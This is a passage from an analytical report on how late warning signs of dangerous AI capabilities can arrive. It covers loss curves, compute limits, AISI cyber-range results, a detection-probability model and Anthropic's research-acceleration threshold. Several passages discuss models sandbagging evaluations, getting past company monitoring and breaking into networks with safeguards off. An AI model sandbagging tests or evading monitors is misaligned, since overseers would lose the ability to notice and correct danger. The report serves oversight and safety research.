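The factor of seven is less certain than the bend. The steep line is based on models released within less than a year, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that the figures may not correct for a change, introduced with GPT-4o in 2024, in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. A change that early could not by itself create a bend in 2026, but it could distort the slow line. If the true early fall were 0.044 a year, the ratio would drop to about 3.5. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the whole shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

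*gw's Shortform* (2026), by the pseudonymous commenter gw, accepts the data but questions what they mean for the future. OpenAI had struggled to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this reading, the steep line reflects a backlog clearing and is not a reason to expect the same pace in 2027. gw doesn't claim that this explanation is correct, only that METR should have considered it first. The explanation is plausible, but it gives little reassurance that humans would get enough warning. Outsiders can't distinguish a backlog that clears within months from a real acceleration, and people outside OpenAI saw the curve nine months after it bent.

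### When loss and ability disagree

Suppose that companies did publish their loss figures promptly. They would still give an unreliable alarm, because a model's abilities depend heavily on the reinforcement learning that comes after pretraining. Anthropic's chief science officer made this point in a reply to Pachocki. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed drawbacks to using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives these figures for OpenAI's models, with scores on an index that combines many capability tests:

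| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss barely changed but the index rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but a lower index than o1 or o3. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph the same way, since it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are nearly three years apart. Anyone watching only the loss in those years would have missed the arrival of models that reason at length before answering.

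Pachocki proposed that companies agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objects that a company could change its measured loss by rearranging its training or the format of the test. A limit on loss would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Anthropic instead proposes combining several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. General capability is probably the easiest of these to measure and the least specific indicator of danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, said of OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

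In 2026 the disagreement reversed, with loss falling much faster while broad capability indices stayed close to their existing trends. On the index published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, o3 scored 147.06 in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.07 in December. A straight line through those two points predicts 157.9 for March 5, 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro. That model scored 158.55, a difference well within the index's margin of error. In a December 5 note, summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggests that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens, which may explain why loss broke trend when the indices did not. METR presents this as a hypothesis and had reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

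The indices have also changed slope sharply. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on three measures, though a fourth measure showed no acceleration and several other curves fitted the data nearly as well. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments begun in 2024, the pseudonymous author argues that the slope of OpenAI's trend roughly doubled in 2024 and that of Anthropic's in late 2025, with steady progress before and after each change. The author suspects that both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which the two companies adopted at different times. If that is right, trend lines worked well for most of the period but failed at the two points when a developer most needed to revise its plans.

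### From no successes to no failures

A steady index can also hide a rapid change in one dangerous ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks and lets models attack them. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", an attack on a small, weakly defended network. It then built harder networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber-defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

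On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed; an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the previous generation, failed every time.

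The test conditions favoured the attackers. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public models. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the simulated network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is strong evidence of what the model itself can do, but these conditions mean it doesn't show that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a real company. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing power.

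All-or-nothing scoring may account for part of this jump. A model that could complete the whole attack one time in 20 would still fail 12 runs in a row 54% of the time (0.95^12). GPT-5.6 Sol may have been closer to completing the attack than its score indicates, and the number of stages it completed would be a better measure of that than its failed runs. Still, nearly all the improvement in complete break-ins came in one generation of models.

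AISI's testing detected the ability but gave no lead time on the Zero Energy network. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, reports that experts spent five months building the network and AISI expected it to remain unsolved for some time, yet the new models solved it at the first attempt. Building a test adds to the time it takes to notice a danger, and a developer may release another generation of models before the test is finished. By the time AISI published the result, OpenAI had released both models with their safeguards on. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

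AI models went from failing nearly all of the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 to passing most of it in about eight months. The test places a model in unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules it has to work out. When it came out in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up, according to two of Mowshowitz's reviews, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100% on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, but only the standard scores are comparable with the March result. The gap of almost 30 points between the two set-ups measures the effect of elicitation, and a safety team that had tried only the standard one would have underestimated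 the model by that much.

Both of these tests were new and deliberately difficult. Designers of such tests choose tasks that current models fail, so a starting score near zero is partly a result of the design and doesn't show that the underlying ability was absent. Forecasting is still difficult, because a new test has no past scores to extrapolate from, and a test old enough to have many may already be too easy.

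### Computing power as an early sign

Many proposals for overseeing AI rely on measuring the computation used to train a model, which regulators could check before the model exists. Large training runs need many specialised chips, which are hard to hide. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

Kaplan's reply to OpenAI undermines that approach. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10^26 operations to train, including reinforcement learning, and many took considerably less. Outside estimates of the company's training computation have typically been too high, and Kaplan writes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability. Lifland and Kokotajlo had seen hints of the same thing in February.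 They were very unsure, but their best guess was that no company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier. Epoch AI's index still rose steadily through that year.

Researchers express the relationship through effective compute:

effective compute = operations used × efficiency of the training method

A limit on operations controls how much computation a developer uses, but not how efficiently they use it. If a dangerous ability takes 3 × 10^26 operations today and methods become three times as efficient, a developer can reach the same ability with 10^26. If the limit is 10^26, any further improvement would put the model below it, and the amount of computation would not alert a regulator.

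backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, drew out the consequence for international agreements. One proposal, known as Plan A, would let researchers publish better training methods freely, on the reasoning that inspectors would be monitoring every computing cluster big enough to exploit them. If frontier models need much less computation than people thought, smaller clusters that nobody monitors become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause in development could not safely last as long.

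Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that Kaplan's claim covers only most of the year's Claude models, so the largest and most capable ones may have used more than 10^26 operations. If the most dangerous abilities appear only in those models, a limit might still catch them for a while. But Nesov's own example leaves little margin. If Claude Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10^26 operations, and the new methods of 2026 are about three times as efficient, an equally capable model would now need about 10^26.

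Kaplan still describes computing power as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to try out ideas. Regulators could therefore monitor a company's total computing power, which is harder to reduce than the amount used in a single training run. The total would show which companies could build a dangerous model, but it would not reliably show when, since it also grows when a company takes on more customers.

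## Testing against a danger threshold: how late the alarm can be

Computing power and trend lines can't show when a particular model becomes dangerous, so developers also test the models themselves. They usually start by naming a danger, such as attacks on well-defended networks, and choosing the level of ability at which a model would need stronger protection. They then build tests for that level and run them at intervals. The alarm is an early-warning threshold set somewhat below that level. When a model reaches it, the developer adds the protection or stops work on the model.

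Even if a developer follows every step, the alarm can go off late. Part of the delay comes from the gap between tests, which is easy to calculate. The rest comes from tests that a dangerous model happens to fail, and is much harder to estimate.

### Anthropic's first rule

Anthropic (2023) put numbers on the procedure in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It borrowed the idea of safety levels from laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at level 2. A model would belong at level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance with biological weapons, or if it succeeded at half of a list of tasks testing for early signs that it could copy itself and survive on its own. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

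Anthropic promised to test for level 3 every time effective compute grew fourfold, even in the middle of a training run, and also every three months. The three-month rule would catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. It was sensible because the company tracked effective compute through measures such as loss, and loss can stay flat while ability rises, as happened between GPT-4o and o3.

Anthropic also aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, so that a model would set off the alarm at about a sixth of the effective compute that would make it dangerous. Suppose a training run uses computation at a steady rate, and on day 25 the model scores just below the alarm. Under the fourfold rule, the next test falls on day 100, when the model sets off the alarm. It would become dangerous on day 150 (6 × 25), so the developer has 50 days left. That is enough time to stop the training run, which Anthropic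 had promised to do if its protections weren't ready, but not enough to build the safeguards in the earlier hacking example.

During the pause, the company would check whether the alarm had been too cautious. If it had, staff would write new tests and amend the policy before resuming training. If the model was close to level 3, training would stay on hold until the protections were ready. Anthropic also planned for the possibility that the alarm would fail. If a model turned out to have passed the level already, the company would lock down access to it at once, and company leaders would decide whether to delete it. If a model already on sale proved more capable than the tests had shown, the company would stop offering it to new customers and look for urgent risks.

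In October 2024, Anthropic doubled the three-month testing interval to six months and dropped the sixfold buffer, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The shorter interval had led its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. Anthropic dropped the buffer because the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to show how large it should be. This undermines the 50-day calculation above, which depends on the alarm going off at a sixth of the dangerous level, because nobody could confirm that it would.

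### When developers test now

Anthropic now issues a Risk Report, which includes test results, every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in use inside the company poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Those 30 days start when staff reach that conclusion, so the deadline doesn't limit how long they take to reach it. Some of the company's thresholds, including the one for AI-accelerated research, depend more on judgement than on a test score.

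OpenAI ties testing mainly to releases. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tests every frontier model it plans to release, and any agent that substantially advances what its systems can do, even if only staff will use it. New ways of using an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, can also require new tests. Automated tests come first, and the company chooses in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. Experts can then investigate more slowly. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could be dangerous while still in development, the company also schedules a test during development.

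Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, except for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. Later versions get a lighter check to decide whether they need another full assessment. Google also sets "alert thresholds" meant to flag when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress becomes too fast for the safety margin, the company may test more often or move the thresholds.

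Of the three, Google comes closest to meeting the timing condition, that people notice and act before danger arrives, because it links the margin to the pace of progress, but it doesn't publish a figure. It may also adjust an alert threshold after a model sets it off, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level. That is reasonable when the alarm was too sensitive, but a company that wanted to release a model soon would have a motive to reach the same judgement.

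### The chance of missing a crossing

None of these schedules establishes how likely the tests are to reveal an ability that an AI system has. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) built a mathematical model of that probability in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*.

They place all dangers on a single scale, *y*, from harmless to most severe. An AI system has a true level on this scale, *y*ₜ, which nobody can observe directly. It fails every test above its true level. Below that level it may pass or fail, because tests are imperfect. The testers' estimate of the danger is the highest level at which the system passes a test, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

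How far it falls short depends on the test sensitivity, *r*, which measures how well the tests cover each part of the scale. Across a very short stretch of the scale, the chance of a successful detection is *r* times the length of the stretch. For the estimate to come out at *y* or lower, the testers must find nothing in any of the short stretches between *y* and *y*ₜ. Multiplying the chances of finding nothing in each gives

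chance that the estimate is *y* or lower = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with *u* running from *y* to *y*ₜ

The bias is the average estimate minus the true level. If *r* is the same everywhere, the bias soon settles at about −1/*r*, so tests with *r* = 2 put a system half a unit too low on average, and tests with *r* = 0.5 put it two units too low. (The paper calls the bias positive, but its own formula makes it negative.)

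The chance of noticing that a system has crossed a threshold depends on the overshoot, meaning how far past the threshold the system has gone:

chance of having noticed = 1 − exp(−*r* × overshoot)

The chance of detection is zero when the system crosses the threshold, however good the tests are. It rises as the system moves further past the threshold and can pass more of the tests above it. An alarm in this model is therefore always somewhat late, so a developer needs to set the threshold below the level of real danger.

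Suppose the dangerous level is one unit above an early-warning threshold, and *r* = 2. The time left after a given overshoot depends on how fast danger is rising:

| Overshoot | Chance of having noticed | Time left at 1 unit a year | Time left at 2 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 39% | 9 months | 4.5 months |
| 0.5 | 63% | 6 months | 3 months |
| 1 | 86% | None | None |

So at either speed, there is a 14% chance that the system becomes dangerous before anybody notices it has passed the warning level. But the chance of being ready in time depends on the speed. The developer in the hacking example needed five months after noticing. At one unit a year, it has to notice within seven months of the crossing, and by the formula its chance of doing so is 69%. At two units a year, it has to notice within one month, and the chance drops to 28%. Above 2.4 units a year, even an instant alarm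 comes too late.

These figures assume that testing is continuous and that the tests stay equally good. If the developer tests only every three months, it could wait almost three months longer for the alarm. Faster progress may also lower *r*, because testers can write only a limited number of tests each month. If danger rises twice as fast and they write tests at the same rate as before, there will be half as many tests for each unit of the scale. Starting from *r* = 1, this would reduce the 28% to 15%.

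### Missing tests and shrinking budgets

Bova and colleagues then ran scenarios on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5 and danger rising by one unit per time step. When *r* was 2 everywhere, testers took 0.5 steps on average to notice that danger had crossed the threshold. When *r* was 0.5, they took 1.5 steps, and in just under 10% of cases they still hadn't noticed when danger reached the top of the scale.

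Next, they cut *r* to 0.1 above level 6, as if the testers had run out of money for the harder tests. The good tests now missed about 10% of crossings. The weaker tests missed about 40%, because their *r* stayed at 0.5 only between levels 5 and 6 (exp(−0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 4) = 41%). But the weaker tests' average delay fell from 1.5 steps to 1.27, because the average includes only the crossings that testers noticed, and many that they would have noticed late now went unnoticed. A developer that judged its testing by how quickly past alarms had gone off could be misled in the same way.

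When the threshold itself was in the poorly tested region, both sets of tests missed more than 80% of crossings. No test at level 4, however good, can show that a system has passed level 5. To detect a crossing, testers need tests just above the threshold, where the system's abilities are new and tests are hardest to build.

Putting nearly all the effort into severe tests also works badly. When Bova and colleagues swapped the two values, so that testing was sparse up to level 6 and better beyond it, the average delay grew by about one step. Testers also could no longer see a system approaching the threshold. By their formula, a system at a true level of 5 would on average appear to be at about 1, so a government relying on that estimate would see no reason to prepare.

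They expect competition to produce the first of these gaps, too few severe tests. Developers want to release before their rivals, which leaves less time for testing, so in one simulation spending on new tests starts high and falls quickly. The estimates get more accurate at first, because the early spending also paid for tests of levels that no system had yet reached. Just past the threshold, systems outgrow those tests. The estimates suddenly become much too low, and people are very unlikely to notice that the threshold has been crossed. They could be most confident in the testing shortly before it fails, since its recent record would look good.

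Bova and colleagues built the decline in spending into their simulation, so the result can't show that developers will cut their testing. But severe tests can run short without a budget cut, as AISI found when new models beat its hardest network at the first attempt.

Bova and colleagues advise anyone with a fixed testing budget to split it between severe tests and tests close to the level that current systems seem to have reached. Testers who concentrate only on current systems use past estimates to decide where to look next, so if those estimates were too low, the new tests will be aimed too low as well. If testers concentrate only on the threshold, they can't see the trend towards it, and the lack of warning signs may encourage developers to go faster. Bova and colleagues give no ratio for the split, but they argue for starting early, because testers who start late have to build the same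 tests in less time and with less knowledge of how quickly danger is rising.

### Where the model is too simple

The single scale is the most obvious simplification. OpenAI and Google both set separate thresholds for different dangers, because a model can be excellent at hacking and still be little help with a biological weapon. A developer could apply the formula to each danger separately, but that would miss abilities that become dangerous in combination. OpenAI gives the example of a model that is good at hacking and can also work for long periods without direction. Such a model might get past the company's monitoring, and OpenAI could then lose its ability to track any other risk. Separate tests might show the model safely below the threshold for each ability when the two together were already a serious problem. Bova and colleagues leave combinations like this to future work.

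The formula also assumes that failing one test doesn't change the chance of failing the next. But the same team usually runs many of the tests with the same software and instructions, so a mistake in elicitation can make a model fail all of them. Suppose there is a 20% chance of such a mistake, and *r* is 2 otherwise. After one unit of overshoot, the chance of having noticed is 69% instead of 86%, and it can't exceed 80% no matter how dangerous the model becomes. Adding more tests of the same kind wouldn't help, though a second team with its own methods might.

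Nobody has measured *r* for a real set of tests. Bova and colleagues looked at evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and concluded that they couldn't work out *r* from the published results. The percentages above therefore show how the chance of noticing changes with better tests or faster progress, but not what that chance is for any actual developer. The formula also leaves out false alarms, which real tests produce and which Anthropic had to plan for in 2023.

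The assumption most likely to fail as models improve is that the model doesn't resist the test. Bova and colleagues treat *r* as a property of the tests alone. If a model can recognise an evaluation and deliberately do badly on it (sandbagging), then *r* also depends on the model, and could fall just as the danger rises. Scores might even fall as the danger rose, and people would conclude that models were becoming safer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges, among other limitations, that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that the relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale. A sudden change would be a problem even if the model cooperated fully.

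### Why a failed test proves little

A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, but a failed attempt may be due to poor elicitation rather than a lack of ability. Anthropic pointed out in 2023 that a model trained to be harmless may refuse a dangerous task it could do, and that a model tested midway through training may not yet have gone through the final stages that would make it more capable. The company concluded that it was "not currently possible to truly upper-bound the capabilities" of such models. OpenAI tries to reduce the problem by testing versions of its models that rarely refuse, but it still treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people might later get a model to do.

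The formula shows roughly how much a negative test result should reassure anyone. Suppose experts think there is a 30% chance that a model has passed a threshold by half a unit, and the tests then find nothing. With *r* = 2, the chance should fall to about 14%. With *r* = 0.5, it should fall only to 25%. In both cases, a press release could truthfully say that the model did not reach the threshold in testing.

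Outsiders may also try harder than the testers did to draw out a model's abilities. Google accepts that their effort may be far greater than its own, so it makes its tests conservative. It makes an exception for AI research abilities because it doesn't expect outsiders to work much harder than its own staff at drawing those out. For these abilities, it can also look at how much its models are already speeding up its own work.

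One response is to treat weak or missing evidence as counting against continuing. From October 2024, Anthropic did this by requiring a positive argument that a model was still far enough from a threshold, instead of relying on a fixed list of tests that the model had failed. This rule can also stop work on a harmless model, and the argument still usually relies on the same kind of tests.

OpenAI acted on this principle in August 2026 with Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the higher of its two thresholds for hacking. OpenAI had reached that view the night before, after a few days of tests and on the advice of experts. Without waiting for proof, it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. OpenAI's *Path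 to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold 25 days after the first announcement. At the faster pace in the table above, 25 days would be about a seventh of the whole margin.

OpenAI was less successful at preparing in advance. In its 2025 framework, it expected to update the rules before any of its models reached Critical, and promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, still described the update as future work. By then the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, partly because of a separate security incident. Its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold, and its engineers were writing and installing stricter security rules for a model that already existed.

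## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research: was the crossing noticed?

Anthropic crosses its threshold for AI-accelerated research when AI that does AI research doubles the pace at which AI improves. No single test can settle whether this has happened, because it depends on how fast the whole company is improving its models. OpenAI, by contrast, could test Astra by having it attack computer networks. Anthropic told investors on November 10, 2026, that it had crossed the threshold. Five days earlier, METR had found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed it by mid-July.

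The case is unusually well documented. Anthropic publishes regular risk reports, and it had let METR study its internal data for eleven weeks. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe its risks to investors in writing.

### An alarm at twice the usual pace

Anthropic worries about a feedback loop in which better models speed up research and faster research produces better models. Its August 2026 Risk Report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes the most acute version. In a single year, AI-driven research would have the same effect as multiplying training compute by between 10³ and 10¹⁰. Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace as "a potential early warning, rather than evidence that the threat has already materialized".

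*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the policy's two ways of meeting the threshold. The replacement test is whether a model could stand in for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The pace test is whether one year now brings as much progress as two years at the baseline rate. A company could pass the pace test long before the replacement test, since very good tools can make people much faster without making them unnecessary.

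For the pace test, Anthropic compares current progress both with what it would expect if AI contributed little to research and with the fastest sustained progress it has ever seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to produce further acceleration. These conditions keep a hiring spree or a large purchase of chips from triggering the threshold. But measurement alone can't show whether the test has been met, because someone has to estimate how fast the company would have moved without AI.

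### How the wording changed

In March 2025, Anthropic's policy had two thresholds for AI research. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The higher one required Anthropic to observe or project a dramatic acceleration, with two years of average 2018–2024 progress happening in one year. The company estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year in that period, so doubling the pace meant growth of roughly 1,000-fold in a year (35² = 1,225). The range that Anthropic gave in August 2026 for the most acute danger also starts at roughly 1,000-fold, so the 2025 threshold would leave no margin below the low end of that range.

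Anthropic published its first Risk Report under a rewritten policy in February 2026. It mainly assessed whether its best model, Claude Opus 4.6, could fully automate research in key fields, including AI, and judged the model to be far from that. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and objected that it overlooked a substantial acceleration of research before full automation, which could also be dangerous.

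METR published that objection in May. By then, according to *Autonomy Threat Models*, version 3.1 of the policy already named a doubling of the pace of AI progress alongside full replacement. Anthropic had also begun to distinguish gains in researchers' productivity from gains in the pace of AI progress, on the grounds that extra research effort has diminishing returns. Making staff about four times as productive would not double the pace of progress.

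A simple formula shows why. Suppose that progress rises with research effort according to

pace of progress = (research effort)^α

and that everything else, such as the supply of chips, stays fixed. If α were 0.4 (an invented value), fourfold productivity would speed up progress by a factor of 1.74, and a doubling would require staff to be 5.7 times as productive. The fourfold figure is itself in doubt. It came from Anthropic's account of its Mythos model, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* spells out one demanding interpretation. Anthropic would have to be as well off with AI as it would be without it if every technical employee did four hours' work in each hour, meetings and thinking included. The post's author thought that very unlikely.

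Anthropic updated the threshold again before the August report. Mowshowitz found the new wording more specific and harder to parse, but acceptable. Mowshowitz has a larger complaint about companies in general, expecting that if a model technically crosses a line but seems harmless, they will change the line or find another way to ignore the crossing. Mowshowitz thinks the bar for changing a rule when a crossing is near should be much higher.

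The distinction between productivity and progress corrects a real confusion. The 2025 policy also already allowed for projections, so Anthropic did not add the reliance on expectations at the last minute. Still, outsiders who wanted to hold the company to its threshold in 2026 had to keep checking whether its definition had changed.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic had limited evidence for its February judgement. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because most of the tests had become too easy for the models. Anthropic had also counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, but partly because of later evidence, including METR's own evaluations. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original report.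 Anthropic had written in that report that it hoped to develop new methods as the existing ones stopped being useful.

By August, Anthropic had more evidence. For the replacement test, it used CoBench, in which a model has to find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's researchers had run into and solved in the past. Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview, its leading model in the spring, could already diagnose reliably. On the rest, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model known only as Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic put the score at which a model could replace its research staff at about 85%, but nobody can check that figure until such a model exists.

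For the pace test, Anthropic tracked the AECI, its own version of Epoch AI's capability index. Its Opus models were on the existing trend line, and its Mythos models were several months ahead of it. Anthropic believed that AI assistance had not caused the Mythos jump. Model 2 did far better than Mythos 5 on CoBench but was only 1.5 points ahead on the AECI, which Mowshowitz reckons is about a month's progress. He guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for research and did not try to improve its general skills. If so, a general index may be slow to reflect the research ability that this threshold concerns.

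Anthropic had published other signs of acceleration. *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its software, and that each engineer was producing eight times as many lines a day as before. The paper warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the true gain, because counting lines ignores their quality.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic concluded that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. It was fairly confident that a speed-up in 2025 had causes other than AI, but thought that its models had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. SiliconANGLE quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before. Anthropic rated the overall risk from automated research as low, up from very low in February.

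Anthropic expressed more concern in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. "Less than a factor of 2" was therefore accurate, but with this much uncertainty nobody could tell 1.97 from 2, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

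### What METR found

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff on its study of Anthropic, which ran from August 12 to October 29. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

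METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3. The best public evidence for this is again the AECI:

| Calculation | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
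| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's recent progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

The estimate also depends on models that the public has never used. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an earlier figure of about 1.7, which rises to 1.9 when Anthropic's recent internal models are added. Someone who looked only at released models could still argue that there had been a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Even careful observers outside the company were therefore badly placed to notice the crossing. Even specialists had expected less. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up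 of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, and stresses how uncertain that is. The share matters because Anthropic's policy calls for comparing the new pace with both the old pace and the pace the company would have reached without AI. If the old pace is 1, the new one is 1.9. If AI accounts for 80% of the additional 0.9, the pace without AI would have been 1.18, and AI multiplied that by about 1.6 (1.9 / 1.18). The increase is therefore very nearly a doubling by the first comparison, but well short of one by the second.

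METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold by that date. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. METR's Ajeya Cotra read the finished assessment and the policy in November and thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then. The two views are about dates almost four months apart, so both may be right.

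Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether important findings depended on the redacted material. Important findings did depend on it. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material included forecasts for future models and an analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR did report its conclusion from that analysis, that it saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

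Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason, because faster progress is the danger the threshold is meant to detect. METR also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence could support more than one interpretation, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. Publishing everything might not have settled the question, but more people could have tried to answer it.

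### From "imminently" to "met"

Anthropic took its final steps towards declaring the threshold met in documents that few people read for safety news. One was its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that an American company must file before it sells shares to the public. Zinner compared its successive versions, along with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the safety document that accompanied the model.

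| Date | Document | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | Prospectus | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| November 2 | First amendment | This had already happened in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 9 | System card | Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Second amendment | It had met the threshold |

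The last two entries are a day apart and seem to conflict because Anthropic was judging different things. In the system card, it was judging one model, which it did not think was close to replacing its researchers, while in the amendment it was judging the company's progress as a whole. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and explicitly not on what it had observed from current models. The policy permits this because Anthropic can meet the pace test by either observing or expecting a doubling. The earlier "imminently" is also consistent with the timing, since the two amendments were eight days apart.

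There is a good argument for acting on expectations. In the filing, Anthropic wrote that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators", and the delay can be long. Suppose that the pace of progress suddenly doubles and stays there. After *t* months, the progress made over the previous 12 months, measured in years of normal progress, is

1 + *t*/12

so after six months the company has seen only one and a half years' worth, and it takes a full year to observe the doubling that the policy describes. Even if the pace tripled, the observation would take six months. In terms of the timing condition, a company that insisted on seeing the doubling in its results could spend up to a year just noticing it.

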